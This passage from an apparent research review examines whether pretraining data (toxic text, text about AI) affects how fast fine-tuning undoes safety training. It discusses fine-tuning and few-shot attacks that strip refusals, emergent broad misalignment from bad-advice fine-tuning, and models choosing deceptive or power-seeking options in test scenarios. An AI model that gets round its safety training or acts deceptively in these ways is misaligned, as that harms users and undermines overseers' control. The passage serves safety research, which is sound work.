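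*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens. Introducing them at the start, or after 20% or 60% of the run, produced a safer base model than training on safe text throughout. With ordinary sampling, the model that got them from about 20% onward was the safest after math fine-tuning. These results support teaching models about harm during pretraining. They don't show whether the safe-only model was less safe because it saw no toxic text or because it got no lessons about such text, since every model it was compared with got those lessons.

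### Toxic data can make toxicity easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering the model's activations away from a toxic direction. The table gives toxicity for one set of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

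| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model with toxic data started out worse but ended up better, especially with steering and preference training. Li and colleagues explain this through entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between one feature's direction in the activations and any other's. If the directions for toxicity and politics have a cosine of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the politics direction. With a cosine of 0.2, they move only 0.2 units along it. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, rare features became less entangled when the researchers added more examples of them. In Olmo-1B, toxic data made toxicity easier to detect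 from the activations, although accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

The first row of the table is also relevant to the reactivation question. Even without 4chan data, the model scored 41.4, not far below the model trained on a great deal of abuse. Some of the prompts were themselves toxic, and a model can continue a hostile text without having seen many like it. The web text also contained a little toxicity. Still, the model could produce toxic language even though its training data left out an obvious source of it.

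Li and colleagues did not test how quickly toxicity returns when the detoxified models are fine-tuned, and more toxic training data could plausibly speed or slow its return. Lee and colleagues found that preference training bypasses toxic components, so a model trained on more toxic data may have more to reactivate. But if toxicity is less entangled with other features in such a model, training on ordinary tasks should disturb the suppression of toxicity less.

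### The same fine-tuning after different pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the text about AI systems in models' training data. It compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each: one trained on ordinary data, one on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two with extra synthetic documents about either misaligned or well-behaved AI. All four then had identical alignment training.

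This comes close to the test proposed earlier for Poppi and Lukas's hypothesis, in which models with different histories get the same alignment and the same harmless fine-tuning. Before alignment, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option in 45% of two-choice scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI. After alignment, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% and 9%. The researchers then trained the models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming. The rates generally stayed where alignment had left them and did not move back toward their pretrained levels.

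That is evidence against a general pull toward pretraining, with some reservations. Alignment had changed these scores only moderately, so they could not have moved back far. The multiple-choice questions came from the models' earlier training, and the programming data came from the same collection as the alignment data, which may have helped keep the models from reverting. The scenarios also measured choices about matters such as deception and power, not refusals.

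Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. So a model can become broadly misaligned without having been trained on much text about malicious AI. But the filter left in text about human villains, so a model could still have learned something like Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" from crime novels.

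### The closest experiments on harmful compliance

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight chat models to comply with harmful requests. One had ordinary pretraining, and the other had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The researchers used 3,900 examples for five epochs, about 1,200 steps, and tested the models on 250 other requests. On average, filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning.

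This is the best available evidence that missing harmful text does not protect refusals the way missing facts protect against the return of knowledge. It does not settle how quickly refusals are lost, though. The original attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used ten examples, and 3,900 examples may be enough to teach the behavior to a model with no trace of it. Two models that started to comply at very different times could look alike by the end of fine-tuning. The score rewarded correct and specific answers as well as compliance, so the filtered model's slight advantage might reflect a lack of knowledge.

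The filtered models were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, which puts examples of compliance in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. A few examples were evidently enough to show these models what to do, even though they had seen less harmful text. Fine-tuning might rely on the same ability to learn from a few examples, but the prompting results can't show whether it does.

Experiments that remove harmful behavior after pretraining support the opposite conclusion. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned three aligned models and fine-tuned both the pruned and original versions on Dolly. The table gives StrongREJECT scores.

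| Model | Original, fine-tuned | Pruned, fine-tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

If pruning removes a model's existing machinery for harmful answers, these results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning uses that machinery and does not quickly build a replacement. That supports the weak reactivation account. But without the machinery, a model's answers would be less harmful whatever had caused it to stop refusing. To find out whether pruning protects refusals themselves, researchers would have to measure how often the model refuses separately from the quality of its answers.

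### The missing comparison

A direct test would take two models, one pretrained on data filtered for toxicity and one on unfiltered data, match their alignment training and starting behavior, and then fine-tune both on the same few examples of offensive answers. Researchers would need to measure toxicity every few steps, on subjects the examples do not cover, and score hostility separately from specific offensive wording. We know of no published experiment that makes exactly this comparison.

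| Result | Most natural reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both models turn toxic equally fast | Stored toxic text is unnecessary | The filter missed enough toxic text to matter |
| The filtered model is slower | Stored toxic text speeds up the change | The filtered model learns any new style more slowly |
| The filtered model is faster | Missing toxic text made alignment weaker | The filtered model has less general ability |
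| Both turn hostile equally fast, but the filtered model's insults are milder | Stored text supplies the wording but not the change in attitude | The toxicity score depends too much on particular words |

Equal speed would show that geometry or forgetting can be sufficient, but it wouldn't rule out that the unfiltered model uses its stored text. The unfiltered model might revive an old behavior in the same number of steps that the filtered model needs to learn a new one, which is quite possible for something as simple as a style. Luo and colleagues' relearning tests had the same problem with the simplest rules.

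If the filtered model needed 20 examples instead of ten, that would suggest that familiarity helps the unfiltered model learn faster. If it needed thousands, that would suggest that ten-example attacks depend on stored behavior. To check whether the filtered model is slower to learn in general, the researchers could teach both models an unfamiliar but harmless style, such as answering in an invented dialect.

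Fine-tuning on offensive examples can test only the weak version of reactivation, because such examples directly train the model to be toxic. Testing the strong version also requires fine-tuning on harmless data, such as recipes. A pull toward pretrained behavior would be a good explanation if the harmless data made the unfiltered model toxic but left the filtered one polite, but not if both models lost their refusals equally.

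Matching the models is difficult because the same alignment training can produce different starting behavior. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the same preference training left the clean model scoring 38.9 and the model with toxic data scoring 27.5. Giving the clean model more alignment training could equalize the scores, but Huang and colleagues showed that the content of safety training affects how fast it is lost, and the amount might too. It is therefore sensible to run the comparison both with equal training and with equal starting scores, and to trust a difference that appears in both.

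Filters also miss some harmful text. If 1% of a 600-billion-token corpus is toxic and a filter catches 99% of that, 60 million toxic tokens remain, far more than ten fine-tuning examples contain. A stricter filter misses less but removes more harmless text. Tice and colleagues designed their filter to miss as little as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents. Losing text this way can change a model's general ability, and in Li and colleagues' experiment a moderate amount of toxic data improved general knowledge.

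Alignment training can also put back some of the content the filter removed, because it usually includes harmful requests and sometimes harmful answers for the model to reject. The researchers would have to keep offensive wording out of the alignment data too, or at least measure each model's toxicity just before the final fine-tuning.

No filter removes all toxic text, so it would help to train several models on different amounts of it, as Li and colleagues did, and plot how many fine-tuning examples it takes to make each one toxic. If that number rises steadily as the toxic share approaches zero, the plot would show that stored content matters, even without a perfectly clean model. A flat line would be harder to interpret, because even the cleanest model's training data might contain enough toxic text to have the same effect.
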